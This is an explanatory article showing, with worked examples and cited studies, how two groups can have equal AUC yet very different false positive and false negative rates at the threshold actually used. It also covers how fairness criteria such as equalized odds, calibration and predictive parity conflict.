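# Equal AUC, unequal errors: how a score over all thresholds can hide group disparities at the one in use

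## What does AUC measure, and what is decided at a threshold?

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well a predictive model ranks cases. A model has an AUC of 1 if it ranks every case in which the predicted event happens above every case in which it does not, and an AUC of about 0.5 if it scores cases at random. Developers of risk tools for courts, child-welfare agencies and schools cite AUC to defend their models. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick et al., 2023) describes how developers typically choose a model by its AUC and then set the threshold for high risk. What happens to the people scored depends on that threshold, and two groups with the same AUC can have very different error rates at it.

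### Scores, thresholds and errors

A *score* is the number a model gives a case, and a higher score means the model rates the predicted event as more likely. It can be a probability, a band from 1 to 10 or a point total on an arbitrary scale. A *threshold* turns scores into decisions. Cases that score at or above it count as positive, which in practice means flagging, detaining, referring or accepting someone. Many risk tools use several thresholds to sort people into bands such as low, medium and high risk.

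A case is an actual positive if the predicted event happens, whether the event is good or bad, such as a repaid loan, a tumour or a missed court date. *Classification*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, warns that this convention often causes confusion. In hiring, a false negative denies someone an opportunity, but when a tool predicts who will default or offend, a false positive harms the person scored.

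Suppose that a court scores ten defendants from 0 to 100 for the risk of missing a court date, releases all ten and waits. Five miss their date; they had scored 95, 90, 70, 55 and 30. The five who appear had scored 80, 60, 45, 20 and 10. With a threshold of 50, the decisions and the outcomes combine into four cells, which statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| | Missed the date | Appeared |
|---|---|---|
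| Scored 50 or more | 4 true positives | 2 false positives |
| Scored below 50 | 1 false negative | 3 true negatives |

All the basic rates come from these cells:

- The **true positive rate** (TPR) is the flagged share of the actual positives: 4 of 5, or 0.8. In medicine its name is sensitivity.
- The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of actual positives that the threshold misses. It equals 1 minus the TPR, here 0.2.
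- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the flagged share of the actual negatives: 2 of 5, or 0.4. Specificity is 1 minus the FPR.
- The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that turn out positive: 4 of 6, or about 0.67.
- The **selection rate** is the flagged share of everybody: 6 of 10.
- The **base rate**, or prevalence, is the share of everybody who is actually positive: 5 of 10.

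If the court raises the threshold to 75, it flags three people, two of whom go on to miss their court date. The TPR drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and the FPR from 0.4 to 0.2. The PPV happens to stay at 0.67. The base rate cannot change, because it does not depend on the threshold.

The PPV has a different denominator from the TPR and the FPR, which makes it sensitive to the base rate. Krupinski (2017), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, gives the example of a guide who tells poisonous frogs from harmless ones with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. In a jungle where half of the 1,000 frogs are poisonous, 83% of the frogs she calls poisonous really are. Where only a quarter are poisonous, the figure falls to 61%, although her sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

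### Drawing the curve and measuring the area

Each threshold produces one pair of rates, an FPR and a TPR, known as an *operating point*. The ROC curve is the plot of all these points, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. For the ten defendants it takes a minute to draw by hand. Start with a threshold above 95, which flags nobody and gives the point (0, 0), then lower it past one defendant at a time:

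| Threshold | Defendant with this score | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | missed | 0.2 | 0 |
| 90 | missed | 0.4 | 0 |
| 80 | appeared | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 70 | missed | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 60 | appeared | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 55 | missed | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 45 | appeared | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 30 | missed | 1 | 0.6 |
| 20 | appeared | 1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | appeared | 1 | 1 |

Each positive moves the curve up by a fifth and each negative moves it right by a fifth, forming a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. The area under the staircase consists of five columns, each 0.2 wide, with heights of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1. The AUC is their total area, 0.2 × 3.8 = 0.76.

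Counting pairs gives the same number without a curve. Matching each of the five defendants who missed their date with each of the five who appeared makes 25 pairs. AUC is the share of these pairs in which the defendant who missed the date had the higher score. The defendants with 95 and 90 outscore all five who appeared. The one with 70 outscores four, the one with 55 three and the one with 30 two. That is 19 of 25 pairs, or 0.76.

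The agreement holds because each column under the staircase belongs to one negative, and its height is the share of positives who scored above that negative. Adding up the columns' areas averages that share over all the negatives, which gives the fraction of positive-negative pairs ranked correctly. So the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative.

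Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, explained this reading to radiologists using real ratings. One reader had sorted the CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems into five categories, from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Of the patients, 58 were in fact normal and 51 abnormal, which gives 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, and the two scans tied in 310. Counting each tie as half a success gives 2,642 of 2,958, or 0.893, which is also the area under the curve when straight lines join its points. Ties count as half because a category that holds both kinds of patient moves the curve up and to the right at once, along a diagonal with half of the rectangle beneath it. The proof that the two quantities are equal, which Hanley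 and McNeil took from earlier work on signal detection by Green and Swets, does not depend on how the scores are distributed.

### Only the order counts

The pair count depends only on which score in each pair is higher, so any change that keeps all the scores in the same order leaves the AUC unchanged. Halving the ten defendants' scores, for example, leaves the AUC at 0.76. But the highest score is then 47.5, so a court that keeps its threshold at 50 flags nobody, and the TPR and FPR are both zero.

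The University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification* illustrates the same point with six houses in the path of a hurricane. One model gives a flood probability of 0.51 to each of the three houses that later flood and 0.49 to each of the three that stay dry. A second model's estimates range from 0.99 down to 0.01. Both models have an AUC of 1, but someone with a limited supply of sandbags would learn far more from the second.

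AUC was attractive partly because it does not depend on the scale of the scores. The usual measure had been accuracy, the share of correct decisions, which works badly for rare events. *Classification* notes that a classifier that predicts every person will not die in traffic next year is nearly always right but has no value for assessing risk. Accuracy also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A developer who knew the misclassification costs could choose the threshold that minimizes their total, but Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve in the Evaluation*, observed that people rarely know them. Bradley also pointed out that accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values each describe only one operating point. If two systems are compared at a single threshold, their ranking may reverse at the next. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for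 Imprecise Environments*, started from the same uncertainty about costs and class proportions, but they kept the curves and combined the best parts of several classifiers.

AUC needs no threshold and no error costs. It needs no base rate either, because the TPR and the FPR each look inside one class of outcome. If ten defendants appear instead of five, with every score among them simply occurring twice, the count becomes 38 pairs of 50 and the AUC stays at 0.76, while the PPV at a threshold of 50 falls from 0.67 to 0.5. (The mix of positives and negatives does affect how precisely a sample pins the AUC down. Even with nearly balanced classes, Hanley and McNeil's 0.893 came with a standard error of about 0.03.)

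Engineers developed ROC analysis in the early 1950s to evaluate radar operators. According to Krupinski, Lee Lusted brought it into medicine in the 1960s through radiology. In the 1990s, machine-learning researchers began using the area under the curve in place of accuracy. Bradley tested it on six medical data sets and recommended it wherever a single number has to summarize a model's performance.

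### Comparing groups

Fairness criteria require the quantities above to match between groups, such as men and women or Black and white defendants. The simplest is **equal selection rates**, also known as demographic or statistical parity, which requires the court to flag the same share of each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to it. First, an employer could satisfy it by choosing qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as the percentages matched. Second, where base rates differ, even a model that predicted every outcome correctly would violate it.

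Their alternative is **equalized odds**, which requires every group to have the same TPR and the same FPR. A perfect predictor always satisfies it. They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal TPRs. They framed it for events that are good for the person, such as repaying a loan. For a tool that predicts a bad event, the equivalent would be equal FPRs, because the actual negatives are the people with a claim to be left alone. An *error-rate gap* is any difference between groups in FPR or FNR at a stated threshold.

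**Equal predictive value**, or predictive parity, means that a flag is right equally often in each group. It is tied to the error rates by arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes the link, with p for the base rate, as

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For the ten defendants at a threshold of 50, this gives 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which matches the count. Any three of the four quantities determine the fourth, so nobody can set a group's error rates and predictive value independently of its base rate.

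**Calibration within groups** means that, in each group, three in ten of the members who receive a score of 0.3 turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. Chouldechova's definition is slightly looser and requires only that, at each score, the share of positives be the same in both groups. The difference is small, because *Classification* shows that a model that meets the looser definition can be made to meet the stricter one just by relabelling its scores. Halving all the scores of a calibrated model would ruin its calibration but not change its AUC.

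Calibration is a condition on every value of the score and involves no threshold. The other criteria depend on both the score and the threshold, so Chouldechova defines each of them "at a threshold". The same score can meet a criterion at one threshold and fail it at another. In Chouldechova's analysis, COMPAS, a ten-point risk score used in American courts, satisfies predictive parity when the cutoff is 4 or higher and only scores above it count as high risk.

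A score satisfies equalized odds regardless of threshold only if it does so at every threshold. Hardt and colleagues show that this happens exactly when the groups' ROC curves are "identical", meaning that any given threshold puts every group at the same operating point. They distinguish these from curves that merely "match", which trace the same line on the plot but reach a given point on it at different thresholds for different groups. With matching curves, a court that applied a shared threshold would still make errors at different rates in each group. Equal AUC is a weaker condition than either, since curves with different shapes can have the same area under them.

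## How can two groups have the same AUC but different error rates?

A *group AUC* is an AUC computed only on the members of one group. It compares each of the group's positives with each of its negatives, so it does not depend on whether the group's scores are high or low relative to a threshold or to another group's scores. Two groups can therefore have equal AUCs but very different error rates at a *shared threshold*, which is one threshold applied to everybody. One cause is a shift, where one group's scores are higher overall. The other is a difference in shape, where the two ROC curves cross but have the same area under them. A model can have both problems at once.

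### Shifted scores

Suppose that a court's risk scores follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. In group A, the defendants who will appear have an average score of 0 and those who will miss their date have an average of 1.19, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The difference between two independent normal scores is also normal, which gives the AUC a short formula:

AUC = Φ((mean of positives − mean of negatives) / √(variance of positives + variance of negatives)).

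Φ(z) stands for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For group A this is Φ(1.19/√2) = Φ(0.84), or 0.80.

Group B is the same, except that everybody's score is 0.5 higher. The averages are now 0.5 and 1.69, the distance between them is still 1.19, and the AUC is still 0.80. The error rates at a shared threshold are another matter:

| Shared threshold | FPR, group A | FPR, group B | FNR, group A | FNR, group B |
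|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 50% | 25% | 12% |
| 1.19 | 12% | 25% | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 2% | 7% | 79% | 62% |

At a threshold of 1.19, the court wrongly flags 117 of every 1,000 defendants in group A who would have appeared, and 245 of every 1,000 such defendants in group B. It also misses fewer of the group B defendants who would not have appeared, 31% compared with 50% in group A. Shifting a group's scores upward always has both effects, because it pushes more of the group over the threshold whether or not they would have appeared. Group B therefore has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate at every threshold in the table and every threshold in between.

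The size of the gap depends on the threshold. The difference in FPR peaks at a threshold of 0.25, where it is almost 20 percentage points. As the threshold rises further, the difference narrows because the court flags fewer people, but the ratio between the groups' rates grows. A defendant in group B who would appear in court is 1.4 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group A at a threshold of 0, and nearly three times as likely at a threshold of 2.

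The two groups' ROC curves lie exactly on top of each other. Adding 0.5 to every score in group B keeps the scores in the same order, so group B has the same operating points as group A, each at a threshold 0.5 higher. In the terms of Hardt and colleagues, the curves match but are not identical. An ROC plot has no axis for the threshold, so plotting the curves doesn't reveal the difference in error rates any more than the AUCs do. The difference becomes visible only if someone marks the point on each curve that corresponds to the threshold in use.

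Hardt and colleagues make this distinction with a more extreme example, a shifted score they constructed. Within each group, positives average 2 points more than negatives, with a standard deviation of 1. One group's scores are 2 points higher than the other's because the score takes the groups' different base rates into account. Both groups have an AUC of 0.92. Yet at a threshold of 0, where positive and negative outcomes are equally likely, the FPR is 50% in the higher-scoring group and 2% in the other. The FNRs are the reverse, 2% and 50%. Because the groups' ROC curves match, using a separate threshold for each group can remove the gap. In the court's case, a threshold of 1.69 for group B gives it an FPR of 12% and an FNR of 50%, the same as group A at 1.19.

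### No limit on the gap

A shift of 0.5 is modest. The largest gap in FPR is 38 points with a shift of 1, 68 points with a shift of 2, and 95 points with a shift of 4, while the AUC stays at 0.80 in both groups.

Rescaling scores, like shifting them, can change the errors without changing the AUC. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues halve all the scores of a model that sorts people correctly into low, medium and high risk. The AUC stays at 1, but at the old thresholds some of the medium-risk people drop into the lowest band and the high-risk people drop into the middle one. They use the example to argue that AUC cannot measure how well scores fit the thresholds applied to them. If only one group's scores were halved, both groups would still have an AUC of 1, but only that group would be misclassified at the old thresholds.

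A second group of ten defendants could behave exactly like the ten in the previous section but each receive half the score, so that the defendant with 95 has a counterpart with 47.5. Both groups would have an AUC of 0.76.

| Shared threshold | TPR, full scores | TPR, halved scores | FPR, full scores | FPR, halved scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
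| 25 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

At a threshold of 50, the model flags only members of the first group. It flags two of the five in that group who would have appeared, although it ranks people equally well within each group.

The same reasoning works for any change to a group's scores that keeps their order. Such a change leaves the group's ROC curve the same but can move the group's position at a given threshold anywhere along it. Equal group AUCs, even perfect ones, therefore put no limit on the error-rate gap at a shared threshold. For example, a model could rank people perfectly within each group, so that both AUCs are 1, but give everyone in one group a score below 50 and everyone in the other a score above 50. At a threshold of 50, the court would flag nobody in the lower-scoring group, giving it an FNR of 100% and an FPR of 0, and everybody in the other group, giving it an FNR of 0 and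 an FPR of 100%.

Such shifts occur in models that people use. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) tested Perspective, a public tool that scores online comments for toxicity, on 77,000 simple sentences built from templates. The sentences mentioned 50 different identities, and half were toxic. Among sentences containing the word "homosexual", the early version of the model had an AUC of 0.98, so it scored the toxic sentence above the harmless one in about 98% of pairs. But when the researchers paired harmless sentences containing the word with toxic sentences from the rest of the test set, the toxic sentence scored higher in only 43% of pairs.

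Because the toxic sentences without "homosexual" scored higher in only 43% of the pairs, there must be thresholds at which the model flags a larger share of the harmless sentences with the word than of those toxic sentences. If it had flagged at least as large a share of the toxic sentences at every threshold, they would have scored higher in at least half of the pairs. The group AUC of 0.98 doesn't show this problem. After the developers added training data to even out how often such words appeared in toxic comments, the 43% rose to 91%, while the group AUC rose only from 0.98 to 1.0.

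The figures show that a trained model can rank a group's members nearly perfectly and still score the whole group too high. They are not estimates of how often the tool went wrong on real comments, because the template sentences were deliberately simple.

### Crossing curves

With a shift, the two groups' scores differ for both positives and negatives. Error rates can also differ when the negatives in both groups have the same scores but the positives' scores are spread differently.

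Group A stays as it was, with negatives averaging 0 and positives averaging 1.19. A new group, C, has the same distribution of negatives, but its positives average 1.88 with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. Some of group C's positives therefore get very high scores, while others score like negatives. By the formula, the AUC is Φ(1.88/√(4 + 1)) = Φ(0.84), which is again 0.80.

Because the negatives have the same distribution, every shared threshold gives both groups the same FPR. Only the TPR can differ:

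| Shared threshold | FPR, both groups | TPR, group A | TPR, group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 4% | 29% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 21% | 48% |
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| −1 | 84% | 99% | 93% |

At a threshold of 2, the model finds 48% of the positives in group C and 21% in group A. At a threshold of 0, it finds 83% in group C and 88% in group A. The curves cross at 0.5, the only threshold at which the groups have the same error rates.

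The AUCs are equal because group C's large lead over a narrow range of FPRs offsets group A's small lead over the rest. Group C's curve is higher by up to about 27 points where the FPR is below 31%, and group A's is higher by a few points over the remaining 69% of the range. An agency that can flag only a few people will work entirely within the narrow range, so it would never use the thresholds where group A's lead evens out the AUCs.

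With a shift, the same group has the higher FPR at every threshold, but when the curves cross, which group the model serves worse depends on the threshold. A tool that sorts people into three bands, with thresholds at 0 and 2, would miss a larger share of group A's positives at the upper threshold and of group C's at the lower one. At the upper threshold, group A is worse off if being identified brings help, such as a place in a treatment programme, while group C is worse off if it brings detention, because a larger share of its positives are identified.

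Separate thresholds cannot fix this either. Suppose the agency wants an FPR of 2.3% in both groups and also wants equal TPRs. Raising group C's threshold until its TPR falls to 21% would take its FPR well below 2.3%. Separate thresholds can equalise both rates only at a point that lies on both curves. Hardt and colleagues point out that this point may be a poor trade-off between the two kinds of error, and here it means accepting an FPR of 31%. They propose randomising instead, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to flag people who score between two thresholds. This can bring a group to any point underneath its curve, but the rates the groups end up sharing can never be better than the lower of the two curves. At an FPR of 2.3%, group C's TPR would have to fall from 48% to 21%, because no threshold or randomisation can raise group A's TPR to 48% at that FPR.

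Medical researchers encounter crossing curves when they compare two tests on the same patients. In *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe two electrocardiogram measures for telling where an irregular heartbeat originates, both with an AUC of 0.74. One is better where the FPR is low and the other where it is high, so a doctor who needs few false alarms should not treat them as interchangeable. He and colleagues consider a comparison of AUCs alone meaningful only if one curve stays above the other throughout. Two continuous curves with the same area cannot meet that condition because they must either coincide or cross, so anyone who finds equal AUCs needs to look at the curves themselves.

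### How loosely the AUC fixes a single point

Normal distributions produce smooth curves, and much larger gaps than those above are possible. Simple geometry gives the limits. An ROC curve never falls as it moves to the right. Suppose it passes through the point with FPR x and TPR y.

- To the right of x, the curve is at least as high as y. The area is therefore at least y × (1 − x).
- To the left of x, the curve is at most as high as y, and to the right it is at most 1. The area is therefore at most x × y + (1 − x).

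Rearranging both statements gives the range of TPRs that a known AUC allows at that FPR:

1 − (1 − AUC)/x ≤ TPR ≤ AUC/(1 − x),

where any value below 0 counts as 0 and any value above 1 counts as 1. With an AUC of 0.80 and an FPR of 5%, the lower limit is 1 − 0.2/0.05 = −3, which counts as 0. The upper limit is 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84. A model with an AUC of 0.80 may find 84% of the positives at that FPR, or none at all.

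At an AUC of 0.80 and an FPR of 5%, a threshold can catch none of the positives or as many as 84% of them. It catches none if a fifth of the negatives score above every positive and the rest score below every positive. Each positive then scores above 80% of the negatives, which makes the AUC 0.80, but a threshold high enough to keep the FPR at 5% flags only negatives. It catches 84% if the highest scores belong to 5% of the negatives, followed by 84% of the positives, then the rest of the negatives, and finally the remaining positives.

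A fair objection is that no sensible model behaves like this. In both arrangements there are scores at which a higher number means a lower chance of the event. If the chance of the event never falls as the score rises, the ROC curve can never get steeper from left to right, and this narrows the range:

| FPR | TPR allowed by an AUC of 0.80, any curve | TPR allowed if the curve never gets steeper |
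|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 to 81% | 2.5% to 61% |
| 5% | 0 to 84% | 12.5% to 65% |
| 10% | 0 to 89% | 25% to 70% |
| 20% | 0 to 100% | 50% to 80% |
| 50% | 60% to 100% | 80% to 100% |

The limits in the last column come from curves made of straight segments, with an area of 0.80 under them. At an FPR of 5%, for example, the lowest possible TPR is on a curve that rises in a straight line from the bottom left corner to a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 40%, then stays level. The highest is on a curve that rises steeply to a TPR of 65% at an FPR of 5%, then runs straight to the top right corner.

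Even with well-behaved scores, two groups with an AUC of 0.80 and an FPR of 5% can have TPRs more than 50 points apart. Groups A and C are well within these limits, with TPRs of 32% and 55% at that FPR. Relative to the rates, the range is widest on the left of the plot, where an agency operates if it has to avoid false positives, and narrow on the right, where the agency would be flagging half of the negatives.

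Even a high AUC can guarantee little about the true positive rate at a low FPR. If the ROC curve can have any shape, the lowest possible true positive rate at an FPR of x is above zero only when the AUC is greater than 1 − x. At an FPR of 5%, for example, an AUC of 0.95 does not guarantee a single true positive.

### What equal areas do guarantee

Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020) prove in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* that two continuous ROC curves with the same AUC must meet somewhere between the two corners. The difference between the curves' TPRs, added up across all FPRs, equals the difference between their areas, which is zero. If one curve were above the other everywhere between the corners, this total could not be zero. So the difference in TPR is either zero throughout or changes sign, and because it is continuous, it can only change sign by passing through zero, where the curves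 meet.

This rules out the worst case that Hardt and colleagues had allowed for, in which the groups' curves meet only at the corners, where the decision-maker flags everybody or nobody. But the proof doesn't show where between the corners the curves meet, and they may meet there only once. The result also depends on the curves being continuous. Curves drawn from a small sample move in steps, so they can cross without sharing an operating point that any threshold produces.

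Vogel and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a hypothetical bank that lends to applicants who score above a threshold. The positives are the applicants who would repay, so a false negative is a creditworthy person whom the bank turns away. The two groups have the same distribution of scores among applicants who would not repay, but different distributions among those who would. In group 0, most applicants who would repay score above 0.80, but a few have low scores. In group 1, no applicant who would repay scores below 0.5, and most are spread almost evenly between 0.6 and 1.

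The two AUCs are equal, so a creditworthy applicant from either group has the same chance of scoring above an applicant who would default. But a bank that wants to avoid defaults will set a high threshold, and at 0.85 it rejects 30% of the creditworthy applicants in group 0 and 60% of those in group 1. If the groups have equal numbers of creditworthy applicants, it rejects twice as many of them in group 1.

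The two groups' error rates are equal only at a threshold of 0.72, where the bank rejects 20% of the creditworthy applicants in each group. The FPR there is about 25%, so the bank also lends to about a quarter of the applicants who would default, which it may be unable to afford. The equal AUCs therefore correspond to equal error rates only under a policy that the bank would probably never adopt. The bank's developers could not have checked the error rates at the threshold in use beforehand, because in the example the bank chooses its threshold after the model is built and changes it as its appetite for risk changes.

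The example is, if anything, mild, because the negatives have the same scores in both groups, so the point where the curves meet corresponds to a single threshold. In general, a meeting point only means that both groups can reach the same pair of rates. When the groups' negatives differ as well, each group may need its own threshold to reach them. In their supplementary proofs, Vogel and colleagues therefore derive one threshold per group from curves that compare each group's positives with its own negatives. They obtain a shared threshold with equal FNRs only when the curves compare both groups' positives with the same negatives.

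If every score in group C rises by 0.5, its negatives average 0.5 and its positives 2.38. Its AUC stays at 0.80 and its ROC curve doesn't move, so it still crosses group A's at an FPR of 31% and a TPR of 75%. But group C now reaches that point at a threshold of 1, while group A reaches it at 0.5.

| Shared threshold | FPR, group A | FPR, group C + 0.5 | TPR, group A | TPR, group C + 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
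| 0 | 50% | 69% | 88% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 58% | 75% |

A shared threshold of 0 gives both groups the same TPR, but their FPRs are 19 points apart. No shared threshold gives them the same FPR, because group C's negatives always score 0.5 higher. A court or bank that has to use one threshold for everybody therefore cannot find one with equal error rates, even though the AUCs are equal and the curves cross as the proof requires.

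## Does an error-rate gap mean that the model is unfair?

An error-rate gap does not by itself mean that the model is unfair. The gap can come from scores that are too high or too low for one group, which is a defect. It can also appear even when every score is exactly right, if the event is more common in one group than in the other. Error rates alone cannot distinguish these cases.

### A gap from exact scores

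Suppose that a court scores defendants for the risk of rearrest, releases them all and waits. The model gives only two scores, 0.2 and 0.6, and both are exactly right in two new groups, again called A and B. Police later rearrest 60% of the people who score 0.6 and 20% of those who score 0.2, whichever group they belong to, so the model is calibrated within groups. Only the mix differs: three quarters of group A score 0.6, but only a quarter of group B. For 1,000 people in each group and a threshold of 0.5:

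| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.6 | 750, of whom 450 rearrested | 250, of whom 150 rearrested |
| Score 0.2 | 250, of whom 50 rearrested | 750, of whom 150 rearrested |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| FPR | 300 of 500, or 60% | 100 of 700, or 14% |
| FNR | 50 of 500, or 10% | 150 of 300, or 50% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Among defendants who are not rearrested, those in group A are about four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Yet every score is accurate, the threshold is the same for everyone, and flagged defendants are rearrested at the same rate in both groups.

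The two groups have nearly the same AUC despite very different operating points. With only two scores, the ROC curve has a single point between its corners, and the area under it is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, which depends only on the difference between the two rates. That difference is 30 percentage points in group A (90% minus 60%) and 36 in group B (50% minus 14%), so the AUCs are 0.65 and 0.68.

The AUCs can even match exactly. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) retells an example about thieves, in which professionals have a 90% chance of reoffending and amateurs have a 10% chance. One group consists of 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other of 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. If a court flags the professionals, the FPR is 53% in the first group and 1% in the second, while the FNR is 1% in the first and 53% in the second. By the formula above, both groups have an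 AUC of 0.73.

### Why the fairness criteria conflict

The identity that Chouldechova uses to link the error rates to the base rate p takes two steps to derive. As shares of a whole group, the court's correct flags amount to p × (1 − FNR) and its wrong flags to (1 − p) × FPR. Since the PPV is the correct share of all flags, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

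Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the identity. The FPR is 1 × 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.60 for group A and 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.14 for group B. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their FPRs and FNRs cannot both match, except in trivial cases such as a model that never flags anyone wrongly. A developer can let the FPRs, the FNRs or the PPVs differ. Chouldechova prefers to let the PPVs differ in at least some cases, because equalising one error rate while holding the PPV fixed can push the other error rate very high. In data from Broward County, Florida, matching the FPRs that way would have raised the FNR for Black defendants to about 70%.

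Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that involves no threshold. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of actual positives is the same in each group, and the average score of actual negatives is the same in each group. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts every outcome perfectly.

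The proof is short. If a group's scores are calibrated, they add up to its number of positives. Write x for the average score of the negatives and y for that of the positives. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, or

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If x and y, the average scores of the negatives and positives, are the same in two groups with different base rates, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. In the court's example, the negatives average 0.44 in group A and 0.26 in group B, and the positives average 0.56 and 0.40. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately satisfying the three conditions requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. The result holds whether a model or a judge assigns the scores.

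Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If two groups share both error rates, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR), which is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model does no better than chance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) therefore recommends comparing base rates before using equal selection rates as a fairness test.

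Calibrated scores can still give two groups equal error rates at some thresholds, although people sometimes take these theorems to rule that out. Suppose that half of group A score 0.8 and half 0.2, while 38% of group B score 0.63 and the rest 0.10. If all four scores are accurate, the base rates are again 50% and 30%, but at a threshold of 0.5 both groups have an FPR and an FNR of about 20%. Their positive predictive values differ, at 80% in group A and 63% in group B.

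Unequal base rates can also coexist with equal error rates at every threshold if the model is miscalibrated for at least one group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes the conditions. Suppose that a disease is more common in one group, but sick people's test results are distributed the same way in both groups, and so are healthy people's. A model that uses only the test results then has the same TPR and FPR in both groups, but the same score corresponds to a higher risk in the group where the disease is more common.

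### The objection from infra-marginality

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) goes further and argues that unequal error rates are often a poor sign of unfairness. It starts with how a decision-maker should choose a threshold. If the benefit of preventing a violent crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, a court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%, whatever their group. To check that the court applies the same standard to everyone, one should look at people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. The FPR and FNR average over many people whose risks are far from it. Economists call such statistics *infra-marginal*, and they vary with the distribution of risk in a group even when the standard is the same.

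Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race in a sample of about 15,000 American adults. The incidence was 11% among Asian Americans and 9% among White Americans. At a recommended screening threshold of 1.5%, the false positive rate was 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for White Americans. Doctors could close the gap by using a different threshold for each group, but they would then test some people at low risk and leave others at higher risk untested. Nobody would gain from that, since a test mainly affects the person who takes it.

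The two-score example shows the drawback of equalizing the groups' FPRs. To bring group A's FPR down to 14%, the court would have to release about 570 of the 750 people in group A with a 60% risk, while detaining everyone in group B with the same risk. To bring group B's FPR up to 60%, it would have to detain 400 people in group B with a 20% risk.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that for almost every set of group risk distributions, in a precise mathematical sense, no policy that makes the best decision for each person has equal FPRs. The error rates in the example with scores of 0.63 and 0.10 match only because of the exact proportions in each group, and a small change in either group would make them differ.

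An earlier version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), tests the common explanation that a group's FPR is high because the model has worse information about that group. They fitted a model of rearrest for violent offences to the Broward County data. The base rates were 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants, and the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.75. At a threshold of 25%, Black defendants had a much higher FPR, although the model ranked them slightly better. Corbett-Davies and Goel then made the scores of Black defendants less informative by averaging high and low risks together. The FPRs became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, little better than chance.

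That experiment is a serious problem for anyone who would judge a model by its FPRs alone. But the wider argument assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate and that fairness means treating people with the same *risk* alike, and critics can dispute both assumptions.

### Biased labels

A model learns from recorded outcomes, or labels, which may differ from the event of interest. Rearrest, for example, is used as a proxy for reoffending. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, so many people counted as negatives may have reoffended. *Label bias* occurs when such errors affect one group more than another.

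Suppose police catch everyone who reoffends in group A but only 60% of those who reoffend in group B, whatever their score. Group B's 150 rearrests at each score then represent 250 reoffenders, so 500 of its 1,000 members reoffend, the same as in group A. The difference in recorded base rates comes entirely from policing. The 100 people in group B counted as false positives did reoffend, so the group's true FPR is zero and the true gap is 60 points, not 46. A score of 0.6 means a 60% risk of reoffending in group A but a 100% risk in group B. A calibration check would not reveal this, because it would use the same arrest records.

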